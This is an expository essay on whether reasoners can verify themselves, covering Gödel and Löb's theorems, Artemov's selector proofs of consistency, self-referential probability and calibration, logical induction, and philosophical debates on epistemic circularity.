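Hilbert planned to avoid this problem by using only elementary reasoning, which even sceptics accepted. But if PA cannot prove Con(PA), then no part of PA can, and most logicians think the elementary reasoning Hilbert had in mind fits inside PA.

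In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent from outside the theory, by combining very elementary reasoning with one principle that PA does not prove, a form of induction along an ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers. The value of this check depends on whether someone who doubts PA finds Gentzen's principle more credible than PA itself.

PA also proves more about itself than Gödel's theorem might suggest. Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952 that PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so these results may seem to together amount to a proof that PA is consistent. The dispute over selector proofs, described below, is about whether they do.

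### Adding the missing principle

A mathematician who trusts PA has good reason to accept its reflection principle too, and can add it to PA as a set of new axioms. The resulting theory, PA₁, proves Con(PA). But the new axioms allow new proofs, and PA₁ still meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem, so it does not prove Con(PA₁). Adding the reflection principle for PA₁ gives PA₂, which proves Con(PA₁) but not Con(PA₂).

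Turing studied sequences of this kind in 1939, adding consistency statements and related principles, and Solomon Feferman extended his work in 1962. One can combine PA₁, PA₂ and all the later finite stages into a single theory, PA_ω, which does not prove its own consistency either. Adding the reflection principle for PA_ω continues the sequence beyond the finite stages.

Turing also proved a result that seems to offer a way around this limit. He showed that for every true sentence of the form "every number has property A", where a calculation can check A for each number, some version of the stage just after PA_ω proves the sentence. Goldbach's conjecture, if true, is one such sentence. Feferman used a stronger reflection principle and went further along the sequence to reach every truth of arithmetic.

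After the finite stages, someone has to use an algorithm to describe which theories to combine, and the same stage has many descriptions. Turing's method writes the sentence to be proved into the description so that the description is legitimate only if the sentence is true. A mathematician who does not know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true therefore cannot tell whether the description built from it is legitimate.

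Each step also enlarges the *trusted base*, the part of a checking system that people assume is correct because nothing else in the system checks it. Even if a theory is consistent, adding its consistency as an axiom can produce a contradiction. For example, if PA is consistent, then PA with the denial of Con(PA) added as an axiom is also consistent, because PA does not prove Con(PA). But this new theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that it is inconsistent itself, so adding its own consistency as an axiom would contradict what it already proves.

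Gödel's method makes it possible to write a single axiom stating that the whole theory, including the axiom itself, is consistent. But adding this axiom to PA cannot replace the endless sequence, because the resulting theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's theorem.

An agent that acts only on proofs faces the same problem. *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, a 2008 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed Löb's theorem as a limit on self-trust. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which build successors similar to themselves. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a theory T that the action serves its goal, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot work out all the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a proof that whatever the successor proves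 about its actions is true. If the successor also uses T, this is a reflection principle for T, and by Löb's theorem T cannot prove it if T is consistent. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker theory, but then the theory would get weaker with every generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this, but they considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

### Theories too weak for the theorem

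Some theories contain too little arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. Presburger arithmetic has addition but no multiplication. It can express that the sum of two even numbers is even, and Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every sentence in it. The algorithm can therefore check the theory's theorems, but the theory cannot describe the algorithm or its own proofs. Its language cannot encode lists of formulas as numbers, so it has no sentence like Con(PA) to prove.

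The computer scientist Dan Willard found theories that can describe their own proofs and prove their own consistency. They take subtraction and division as basic operations. PA proves that 347 × 28 = 9,716, while one of Willard's theories can prove that 9,716 divided by 28 is 347. But Willard's theory cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. The usual proofs of Gödel's theorem depend on this fact, because they build the codes for long formulas from the codes for shorter ones.

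Such a theory can consistently include the axiom that makes PA inconsistent. Willard adds a sentence stating that the theory, including that sentence, is consistent, and then proves that no contradiction results. The theory can therefore prove its own consistency in one line, by citing the axiom. A reader's confidence in the theory comes from Willard's argument, which uses ordinary arithmetic and so relies on a stronger theory.

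Willard showed in 2001 that what a theory gives up to prove its own consistency depends on the kind of proof involved. Theories that drop only the claim that every two numbers have a product can prove that certain restricted forms of proof never lead to a contradiction. To cover ordinary proofs, which can use earlier results as lemmas without restriction, his theories also drop the claim that every two numbers have a sum, and few mathematicians would want to work without it. Even then, the theories do not prove their full reflection principle.

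### Checking one derivation at a time

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that PA can prove its own consistency. He first made the case in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), and his *Provability of Consistency* (2026) surveys the results since then. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the sentence Con(PA) expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency.

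Artemov reads Hilbert as concerned with actual derivations, which are finite lists of formulas. Consistency is then an infinite series of statements: the number 0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, the number 1 does not, and so on. Con(PA) replaces the series with a single sentence about all numbers. But PA's axioms also hold in *nonstandard models*, which contain extra elements larger than every natural number. In some of these models, an extra element satisfies the formula for encoding a proof of 0 = 1, although no finite derivation corresponds to it. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than consistency, so PA's failure to prove it does not settle whether PA can prove its own consistency.

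If PA is consistent, it proves every statement in the series by calculation. This alone would not prove consistency in PA, because PA might prove each statement without proving anything about the series as a whole. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, therefore asks for a *selector proof*, which has two parts. The selector is a procedure that takes any number n and writes a PA proof of statement n. The verifier is a single PA proof that the selector succeeds for every n. Artemov points out that mathematicians already reason this way. To show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a method that, for any given pair, computes the coefficients of the product and proves them correct.

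Artemov's selector for consistency takes a derivation D and writes a proof in four steps:

1. It finds the most complex formula in D and chooses a truth formula Trₙ that covers it.
2. It proves that every axiom used in D is true according to Trₙ.
3. It proves that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, so every line of D is true.
4. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ, so 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

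Tarski's theorem rules out a single truth formula for all derivations, but each derivation needs only a formula that covers its own lines. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the procedure works for every derivation. Grobner extends the procedure to other theories, including ZF, a standard set theory.

More complex derivations need more complex truth formulas, and PA needs more of its induction axioms to handle them. No finite set of axioms is enough for all of the selector's proofs, which is why the argument does not contradict Gödel's theorem. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, studies such proofs in general, and Artemov credits him with observing that a selector proof that uses only finitely many axioms can always be turned into an ordinary proof of the statement about all numbers. If the consistency selector had used only finitely many axioms, PA would have proved Con(PA).

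### Does the selector proof establish consistency?

The mathematics of the selector proof is not in doubt, but there is disagreement about what it establishes. PA proves that for every x there is a PA proof that x does not encode a contradiction. To conclude from this that no x encodes a contradiction, we have to assume that what PA proves is true, at least for statements of this kind. This assumption is a reflection principle, which PA cannot prove.

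Artemov agrees that PA lacks the principle "if some proof of P exists, then P". He replies that the selector produces a specific proof for every n, and PA can confirm any specific proof by explicit reflection. This works for each n separately. For example, PA proves that derivation number 17 is not a proof of 0 = 1. But a calculation could already show this, and repeating it for 18, 19 and so on never proves the general statement that no derivation is a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov stresses that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. A rule for passing from all the instances to the general statement would add some, including Con(PA).

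For statements that a calculation can check number by number, Gadsby shows that a theory T has a selector proof exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then the statement holds for every number". When the statement is that n does not encode a contradiction in T, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory proves. Gadsby takes no side in the dispute, and he notes that the selectors his theorem supplies may not be of the kind Artemov accepts. He finds the method useful for showing that one theory is consistent if another is. This use also has limits, since PA has no selector proof that PA with Con(PA) added is consistent.

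Selector proofs also exist for inconsistent theories. Consider a procedure that first checks whether x encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does not, the procedure writes out the calculation that shows this. If it does, the procedure uses the contradiction to derive that x does *not* encode such a proof, since a contradiction implies anything. In 2019, the philosopher Richard Kimberly (Riki) Heck raised a related objection on a mailing list for logicians: a fairly weak part of PA proves that PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 can prove every statement in its own consistency series. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that Heck had confused his proposal with a technical notion that Artemov himself had criticized. Heck answered that Artemov's own proof, once formalized, proves the same statement.

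Artemov now excludes such procedures by requiring the selector to come from a sound informal argument that explains why a derivation contains no contradiction. He says that logicians already rely on this kind of judgment when they reject doctored formulas for provability. That is a fair point about Grobner's "provable*", but the problem remains. Artemov applies his own selector to any theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA, and none of the selector's steps assumes that the theory is consistent. PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 proves everything, including that this axiom is true according to Trₙ and that it is not. The selector then certifies that a derivation ending in 0 = 1 does not contain 0 = 1.

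In his 2026 survey, Artemov answers that the informal argument fails when the theory is inconsistent. He is right, because the argument assumes that all the axioms are true. But people who are unsure about the axioms cannot tell whether the argument has failed, and the formal part succeeds whether or not the theory is consistent. In his 2024 paper, he accepts that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

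The appeal to nonstandard models would discredit almost every formula about numbers. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a message to the same mailing list, considers the claim that no three whole numbers, positive or negative, have cubes adding up to 42. Nobody knew whether this was true until a computer search found three such numbers later that year. Had it been true but unprovable in PA, some nonstandard model would have contained three extra elements whose cubes add up to 42. Few people would infer from this that PA's formula fails to express the claim about cubes. Chow grants that Gödel's theorem is strictly about the formula Con(PA), and that applying it to consistency requires assuming that the formula expresses consistency adequately.

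Grobner proposes a less combative reading. Gödel's theorem prevents a theory from proving the single sentence that covers every case. It still allows the theory to have one procedure that produces every proof in the consistency series, even if the procedure relies in each case on the consistency of the few axioms that the derivation uses. On this reading, the selector proof is a real result about how uniformly PA can treat its own derivations, however one defines consistency.

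Artemov's survey makes the larger claim that the selector proof removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI systems. But there was never a barrier to checking derivations one by one, because anyone can see whether a derivation ends in 0 = 1 by reading its last line. The selector instead approves every derivation it receives. Its verdicts are all correct if PA is consistent, but PA's consistency is what was in doubt.

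## Can a reasoner that uses probabilities judge its own accuracy?

If a reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly, any exact probability it gives to the sentence "You give this sentence a probability below 30%" is wrong. If it gives the sentence 20%, the sentence is true, so the reasoner should raise the figure to 100%. But the sentence is false at any figure from 30% upwards, so the reasoner should then lower the figure to 0%, which makes the sentence true again.

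Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what a theory can prove about itself. A reasoner that never claims to have a proof can still face a contradiction, because replacing truth with probability is not enough to remove it. The 30% sentence is closely related to the one Tarski used to rule out a formula for truth, with "has a probability of at least 30%" in place of "is true".

### Approximate self-knowledge

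In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner knows its own probabilities only approximately, though to any desired precision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the work, published an extract in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), comparing the idea with an older remedy that treats sentences like "this sentence is false" as neither true nor false. The older remedy doesn't limit how many sentences lack a truth value, and many of those sentences are not paradoxes. If sentences are given probabilities instead, every sentence has a value, though some values must be strictly between 0 and 1.

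Their reasoner is *coherent*, meaning that its probabilities obey the usual laws. Contradictions get 0, tautologies get 1, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". It also follows a rule about its own probabilities. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A reasoner that gives φ a probability of 42% is therefore certain that this probability lies between 41% and 43%, and between 41.9% and 42.1%, but need not be certain that it is exactly 42%. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a blog post explaining the paper, shows that strengthening "if" to "if and only if" brings the contradiction back.

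Under this rule, the 30% sentence can only have a probability of 30%. If its probability were higher, the reasoner would be certain that the sentence was false and would have to give it 0%. If it were lower, the reasoner would be certain that the sentence was true and would have to give it 100%. At exactly 30%, the reasoner knows that the probability is extremely close to 30% but not which side it falls on, and gives a 30% chance that it is below. An outsider can see that the sentence is false, since 30% is not below 30%.

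The proof that such a reasoner exists uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Each coherent assignment of probabilities is matched with the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the true interval statements about it. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set. The proof does not show how to compute the probabilities. A later post, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, describes an assignment, constructed jointly with Sam Eisenstat, that a program can approach through successive guesses. The guesses converge on the right values, but the program has no general way to determine how close it is.

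The rule's drawback is clearest with the sentence "you give this sentence a probability below 100%" (H). If the reasoner gave H a probability below 100%, it would be certain that it did, and so certain of H, which is a contradiction. It must therefore give H 100%, which makes H false. The reasoner is then certain of a false sentence, although its error about its own probability is smaller than any positive fraction.

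H also prevents the reasoner from believing that it follows the rule. By the argument above, H has probability 100% and is false in any situation where the reasoner's probabilities are coherent and obey the rule. The reasoner gives probability zero to H being false, so it must also give probability zero to any such situation. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves an impossibility result of this kind. Its author had hoped that a reasoner could start with some small confidence in its own reflection principle and strengthen it by conditioning, the standard way of updating probabilities on new information. But a reasoner cannot condition on something to which it gives probability zero, whereas Peano arithmetic can at least be given its reflection principle as a new axiom.

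Other repairs also have drawbacks. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that the principle "if you are certain of something, you are certain that you are certain of it" is inconsistent with a short list of basic axioms. Under both, any reasoner certain of H would also be certain that H is false. *How to express self-referential probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) instead lets some sentences have only a range of probabilities, which in the worst case runs from 0 to 1.

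### A forecaster who cannot doubt the forecasts

Calibration is one common test of a weather forecaster's accuracy. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to passing this test in the long run.

In his theorem, a forecaster starts with a probability for every possible course of events. Each evening, the forecaster uses everything observed so far to give a probability of rain for the next day. Someone then chooses a set of days on which to test the forecasts, using any rule that does not depend on the weather still to come, such as choosing days with a forecast near 30% or days that follow a rainy day. If the set grows without limit, the difference between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days shrinks to zero with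 probability 1, according to the forecaster's own initial probabilities.

Dawid's proof treats the forecasts as a fair game. Each day's error is 1 for rain or 0 for no rain, minus the forecast. The expected error is always zero by the forecaster's own probabilities, whatever has happened before. Dawid divides the error on the first chosen day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3, and so on, then adds the results. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... equals π²/6, so the expected square of the total never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. A standard theorem about fair games implies that a total bounded in this way converges with probability 1, and so the average error goes to zero.

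This is reassuring because it assumes nothing about the weather, not even that rain has a "true" probability. But it also means that no record of failure can make the forecaster doubt the forecasts. Suppose that each evening the forecaster names a temperature and gives the next day's maximum an even chance of exceeding it. After a thousand days, the maximum has exceeded the named temperature 800 times. A coherent forecaster must regard this as a fair coin landing heads 800 times in a thousand tosses by chance. The chance for tomorrow is still one half, because the forecaster already knew the whole record when naming tomorrow's temperature.

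If it has rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the forecaster could recalibrate by saying 20% the next time 30% comes to mind. Dawid shows that this is incoherent for forecasts made day by day, because the 30% should already have taken the record into account. He finds it hard to accept that a coherent forecaster must give miscalibration probability zero, since miscalibration happens all the time and Cromwell's rule forbids giving probability zero to anything that might realistically happen. He recommends that people treat their own probabilities as provisionally as they would a statistical program, and revise or replace them if they perform badly. He admits that this is incoherent and doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

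The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, was less troubled. Coherence only requires beliefs to fit together, so someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also pointed out that Dawid's forecaster has decided in advance how to respond to every possible history, including every future discovery in meteorology. No person can do that, which is a good reason not to apply the theorem directly to people. A person who meets an unforeseen run of failures has made no earlier decision about how to respond, and so has none to contradict. This does not help the ideal forecaster, who cannot change a planned response without contradicting an earlier decision.

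Gordon Belot, a philosopher of science, broadened the complaint in 2013 in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He considered theorems showing that coherent reasoners are certain that evidence will eventually lead them to the truth. He showed that, for reasoners who always remain open to persuasion in either direction, the sequences of evidence on which they fail to reach the truth are typical in a standard topological sense, even though the reasoners give them probability zero. Belot concluded that the theorems count against the Bayesian account of rationality because they show that it requires a kind of arrogance. Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the arrogance comes from countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who drop the rule can doubt that they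 will reach the truth. Dawid's proof uses the same rule, though he believed that his general conclusion did not depend on it.

### Weather that depends on the forecast

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he did not rule it out. None can, because someone who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method could make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

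Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a fixed but unknown chance each day and starts by considering all values of that chance equally likely. After n days, r of them rainy, the forecaster gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose also that it rains exactly when this forecast is below 50%. The first four forecasts are then 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5, and the days are dry, rainy, dry and rainy. The weather keeps alternating and the forecasts approach 50%. A rough check would find nothing wrong, because about half of the days with forecasts near 50% are rainy. A finer check would reveal the failure by separating the days with forecasts below 50%, which are all rainy, from those with forecasts of exactly 50%, which are all dry. Looking only at days that follow a rainy day, as Dawid suggested, also reveals it, since all of them are dry.

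A better forecaster would notice the alternation and might forecast a 90% chance of rain on the next even-numbered day. The adversary would then keep that day dry. No forecasting method helps, because the adversary makes it rain after every forecast below 50% and keeps the day dry after every other forecast, so each forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled Dawid's question with a version in which the weather is partly random. When the forecast is x, the chance of rain is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. It then rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%. The chance of rain never equals the forecast, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at any figure that comes up repeatedly. This does not contradict Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster is wrongly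 certain that the weather will not behave this way.

The adversary is only a way to find a sequence of rainy and dry days on which the forecaster's method fails. Every fixed method has such a sequence, and it could occur by chance. How likely it is to occur depends on the weather, and the forecaster cannot use its own probabilities to determine that likelihood without assuming they are accurate.

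### Forecasting with a random draw

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of weather by choosing forecasts partly at random. This holds even if an adversary who knows the method, the entire record and the odds of each random draw chooses the weather, as long as the adversary must choose it without knowing which forecast was drawn.

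Foster published a simple version of the method a year later. Suppose all forecasts are whole percentages. For each one, the forecaster keeps a running total of the number of rainy days minus the number that forecast implied. The total for 0% can't be negative, and the total for 100% can't be positive. So either some forecast has a total of zero, and the forecaster can use it, or there are two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a positive total and the higher has a negative one.

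Suppose the total error is +6 for 49% forecasts and −3 for 50% forecasts. The forecaster announces 49% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. If it rains, a 49% forecast makes the larger error worse, while a 50% forecast reduces the smaller one. If it stays dry, a 49% forecast reduces the larger error, while a 50% forecast makes the smaller one worse. The larger error is twice the size of the smaller but half as likely to be affected, so the two effects nearly cancel in both cases. The adversary therefore can't steadily increase the errors by choosing the weather, and in the long run the calibration error falls to roughly the one-point gap between neighbouring forecasts.

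The random draw helps only if the adversary fixes the weather before hearing the announced forecast. Real weather meets this condition, but the condition can fail when people react to a published forecast, as when a prediction of a bank run helps to start one. Randomness also did not protect Panigrahy and Sharan's calibrated checker, because its odds had to be right for one particular program.

The method also shows how little calibration measures, since a forecaster who uses it will pass the test without knowing any meteorology. *Calibeating*, a paper on combining calibration with accuracy, illustrates this with weather in which it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first forecaster's predictions are useful for planning. The Brier score, which averages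 the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A reasoner that finds its own forecasts calibrated has therefore learned that its percentages match how often events occur, but it may still know very little about the subject.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

The same problem arises in mathematics, where a reasoner may be unsure whether the result of a long calculation is even, although the answer is already determined. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time. They call a reasoner of this kind a *logical inductor* if, when its probabilities are treated as prices for bets, no efficiently computable betting strategy with limited possible losses can win unlimited amounts against it.

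Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner comes to trust its later beliefs. Suppose it now gives a statement a probability of 10%. If asked how likely the statement is on the assumption that it will give it a probability above 95% next year, the reasoner answers at least 95%. It treats a future change of mind as a sign that it will have found a good reason. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove the corresponding claim about itself, that every statement it proves is true.

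The reasoner's trust in its future probabilities survives paradoxes because it relies on approximate rather than exact knowledge of them. One example is the sentence "The reasoner's future probability for this sentence will be below 50%." If the future probability is exactly 50%, the sentence is false, so the reasoner's probability for the sentence, conditional on that case, is close to zero. If the reasoner knows only that the future probability is extremely close to 50%, it gives the sentence a probability of about 50%. Approximate knowledge also let Christiano and his colleagues' reasoner avoid the paradox in the 30% sentence.

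But the guarantee holds only in the limit. The theorem covers an infinite series of statements, one for each day, and the reasoner's answers may fall short of 95% by an amount that shrinks towards zero over time. The theorem gives no number of days after which the shortfall is sure to be small. It may still be large on any given day, so a reasoner that has to act today cannot use the theorem to show that today's probabilities are reliable.

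People often have good reason not to trust their later beliefs. A guest who expects to feel sure of driving safely after four glasses of wine should not treat that future confidence as evidence that the drive will be safe. Philosophers use the term "reflection" for the requirement that current beliefs defer to expected future ones. Some have defended it with a "Dutch book", a series of bets that each look fair when offered but together guarantee a loss to anyone who violates the requirement. The philosopher Briggs replies that some Dutch books reveal only self-doubt, which is more forgivable than incoherence. Briggs proposes a corrected rule, "Distorted Reflection", that allows for the chance that someone will update their beliefs badly. Someone who is nearly certain of updating well should still come close to following the original requirement.

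### True statements that one cannot accept

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "it is raining, but I do not believe it is raining", even though the sentence is often true of people who have not looked outside during a shower. Anyone who believed the whole sentence would believe that it is raining, which would make the second half false.

A reasoner that knows its own probabilities also can't give some true statements a probability of 50% or more. Let M be the statement "it is raining, and the reasoner gives rain a probability below 50%". If the reasoner gives rain 50% or more, it is certain that M is false. If it gives rain a lower probability, such as 40%, it is certain that the second half of M is true, so it gives M 40% too. M therefore gets less than 50% even when it is true. A friend who can see the rain and knows the reasoner's forecast can be certain of M.

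The belief "I am usually wrong on this subject" is a more troubling case, because people sometimes get strong evidence for it. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish *unreliable* faculties, which don't track the truth well, like a broken compass that points in random directions, from *anti-reliable* ones, which tend to be wrong, like a compass that always points south. They prove limits on how far a rational person can count themselves as mistaken about a subject.

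A reasoner's confidence in its individual answers limits the probability it can consistently give to most of them being wrong. Suppose someone answers ten yes-or-no questions and gives each answer a 90% chance of being right. They must then expect one wrong answer on average. If they also gave more than a one-in-six chance to having at least six wrong answers, that possibility alone would raise the expected number above one. So whatever evidence they have, they can give at most about a 17% chance to most of their answers being wrong, unless they become less confident in the answers themselves. At 60% confidence in each answer, the limit rises to two-thirds.

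Egan and Elga advise that people who learn that one of their faculties is unreliable should hold the beliefs that depend on it less strongly, by an amount that depends on how unreliable it is and what other sources are available. If they learn that the faculty is anti-reliable, they should give up those beliefs entirely. Egan and Elga hold that suspending judgment is the only stable response in that case, and that it is never reasonable to consider oneself an anti-expert, though it can be reasonable to think this of someone else.

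Reversing one's opinions works if only first impressions are reliably wrong, as a hiker can navigate with a compass that always points south. If the person's final opinion is wrong whatever it is, the reversed opinion will be wrong too. Suspending judgment helps when the errors depend on holding a confident opinion. Suppose the weather adversary makes it dry after forecasts above 60%, makes it rain after forecasts below 40%, and otherwise tosses a coin. A forecaster who knows this can say 50% and be right about the chances. But against the original adversary, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, even 50% fails, because a forecaster who knows the rule can work out that the day will be dry. "It will rain tomorrow" then behaves like the 30% sentence, with the threshold moved to 50%.

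Later authors have questioned whether it is always irrational to call oneself an anti-expert. Christensen (2007) connects Egan and Elga's claim to Moore's sentence, and argues that strong evidence of anti-expertise may put different ideals of rationality in conflict, so that no response satisfies all of them. Bommarito (2010) rejects the claim for "agents like us", describing cases in which believing oneself an anti-expert makes a person more rational. Egan and Elga's limits apply to people who know their own degrees of belief and can adjust them at will, which few people can always do. For example, someone who has been late for years because they underestimate journey times may be unable to stop feeling that twenty minutes will be enough. The belief "I am usually wrong about this" does not cohere with that feeling, but it can make them leave earlier.

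## Can a mind show that its own faculties are reliable?

People who discover that they underestimate journey times usually do so by looking at clocks and remembering when they left home. They use sight and memory to find a fault in their judgment of time. They could also check their sight by touching what they see. But every check relies on some faculty, and people have only a few, so if they keep checking, a faculty eventually has to take part in checking itself.

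Evidence that eyesight is reliable itself comes through eyesight. This obstacle does not come from logic or computation. The claim that eyesight is reliable may well be true, and no theorem prevents anyone from gathering evidence for it. Löb's theorem limits what a formal theory can prove about its own soundness, but evidence about eyesight is not a proof.

### The problem of the criterion

The problem that Sextus Empiricus compared to a wheel applies to faculties as well as to single appearances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* derives it from two assumptions: we can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable, and we can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some of its beliefs are true. If both assumptions hold, we know nothing. Touch might confirm a belief from sight, but we would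 first have to know that touch is reliable, and for that we would need memory or some other source. We have finitely many sources, so the chain eventually returns to one we have already used.

In a 1973 lecture, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm divided the problem into two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know something? People he called "methodists" start with a rule, such as that all knowledge of the world comes from the senses, and use it to sort their beliefs. "Particularists" start with beliefs they are sure of, such as that they have hands, and look for rules that fit them. Sceptics hold that nobody can answer either question without first answering the other. Chisholm sided with the particularists but admitted that this begged the question against both methodists and sceptics.

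The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote in the eighteenth century that it is ridiculous to ask a man whether he is honest when his honesty is in doubt. He thought it just as absurd to use reasoning to prove that reasoning can be trusted. He still held that people know their faculties are reliable directly, through common sense, without inferring it from anything else. But "our faculties are reliable" is a general claim that could have been false, unlike "all triangles have three angles", so it is hard to see how anyone could know it directly. And if common sense is the source of this knowledge, Reid needs some reason to think that common sense is reliable, and he can only appeal to common sense again.

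### The track record of perception

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, takes a more hopeful view than Reid's joke suggests. He considers someone who looks out of a kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. The obvious check is to look again. A friend could look instead, or a camera could photograph the scene, but then someone has to listen to the friend or look at the photograph. Astronomers worked out Neptune's existence and position without having seen it, and ecologists with a very advanced theory might work out the goldfinch's presence in the same way. But they would still have relied on observation to develop the theory and to learn the local facts they applied it to.

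Less direct arguments for the reliability of the senses also rely on the senses. Beliefs based on the senses lead to successful predictions, and different observers usually agree, but we find out that a prediction came true by looking, and that other people agree with us by listening to them.

The simplest argument for the reliability of perception is therefore a list of successes:

1. At noon on Monday, Ann believed from looking that there was a tree in front of her, and there was a tree in front of her.
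2. At one o'clock, Ben believed from looking that there was a goldfinch outside, and there was a goldfinch outside.
3. The list continues through a large and varied sample, in which, say, 97% of the beliefs are true.
4. Therefore, perception is reliable.

The premises of this argument are about trees, birds and what people believed, so the argument does not assume its conclusion as a premise. A creature that could detect trees without senses could give the same argument without circularity. The argument is circular for human beings because they can learn that its premises are true only through perception. Alston called this *epistemic circularity* and argued that such an argument can still justify its conclusion.

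His reasoning depends on what it takes to be justified in believing the premises. Suppose a person who seems to see a tree, and has no reason to distrust the experience, is justified in believing there is a tree. A small child can meet this condition without having thought about whether eyesight is reliable. The premises can then be justified before the conclusion is, and ordinary inductive reasoning can extend the justification to the conclusion. The person who gives the argument relies on perception, but can do so without already having a justified belief that it is reliable.

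Some philosophers reply that seeing a tree justifies the belief that a tree is there only if one is also justified in believing that such experiences are reliable. Alston answers that if experience needs a justified belief in its reliability, then the two together should need a further justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. If the demand has to stop somewhere, he sees no reason why it should not stop at the experience.

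Alston accepts that the argument cannot persuade people who really doubt their senses, because they would also doubt the premises. It may help people who still rely on their senses but wonder whether they have good reason to, as Descartes did in his *Meditations*.

He also argues that nobody can have what he calls "fully reflective justification". To have it for a belief, a person must show that the belief is justified, then that every premise used in showing this is justified, and so on until no questions remain. Suppose someone tries this with the reliability of perception. They cite the tree, and then have to show that their belief in the tree is justified. For this they need a principle that beliefs formed from experience in the normal way are justified. On Alston's view, this principle partly asserts that such beliefs are mostly true, so they are now using the claim they set out to support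 as a premise. The same circularity eventually arises whatever belief they start from. Alston concludes that people can examine any of their assumptions, but not all of them at once. He regards this as a setback for philosophers' ambitions, but not as a limit on what anyone can know.

### A stone instead of bread

In a 1993 book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston was less satisfied with this result. If perception is reliable, its track record can show that it is, but the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball. Alston compared the argument to offering "a stone instead of bread", because people who ask whether a source is reliable usually want to separate the trustworthy sources from the rest, and an argument that can be made for every source cannot do this.

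Bondy turns this concession into an objection in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*. Alston's argument appeals to *reliabilists*, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows the process is reliable. Bondy points out that drawing a conclusion from a circular track record is itself a process. People can apply it to tea leaves and gut feelings as easily as to eyesight, and each time they will conclude that the source is reliable. A process that leads to so many errors is not reliable, so even a reliabilist should not accept its conclusions.

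The philosopher Hilary Kornblith suggested a possible exception. Someone unconsciously sensitive to reliability might use circular track-record arguments only for reliable sources. Bondy replies that the hockey player Wayne Gretzky could play well with a bad stick, but the stick would still be bad. This reply depends on treating all circular track-record arguments as one process. If arguments from the track record of eyesight count as a separate process, and eyesight is reliable, then that process never leads to a false conclusion. Reliabilists have argued for decades about how to distinguish one process from another, so Bondy's objection is strong but not decisive.

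Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, identify two further problems, one of which concerns public argument. When people disagree about which sources of belief to trust, and a practical decision depends on the answer, they owe one another reasons that the other side could recognize as reasons. A circular argument cannot provide these, because anyone who doubts the source will also doubt premises drawn from it. So even if Alston is right that we are justified in trusting our basic sources, we may have nothing to offer someone who challenges them.

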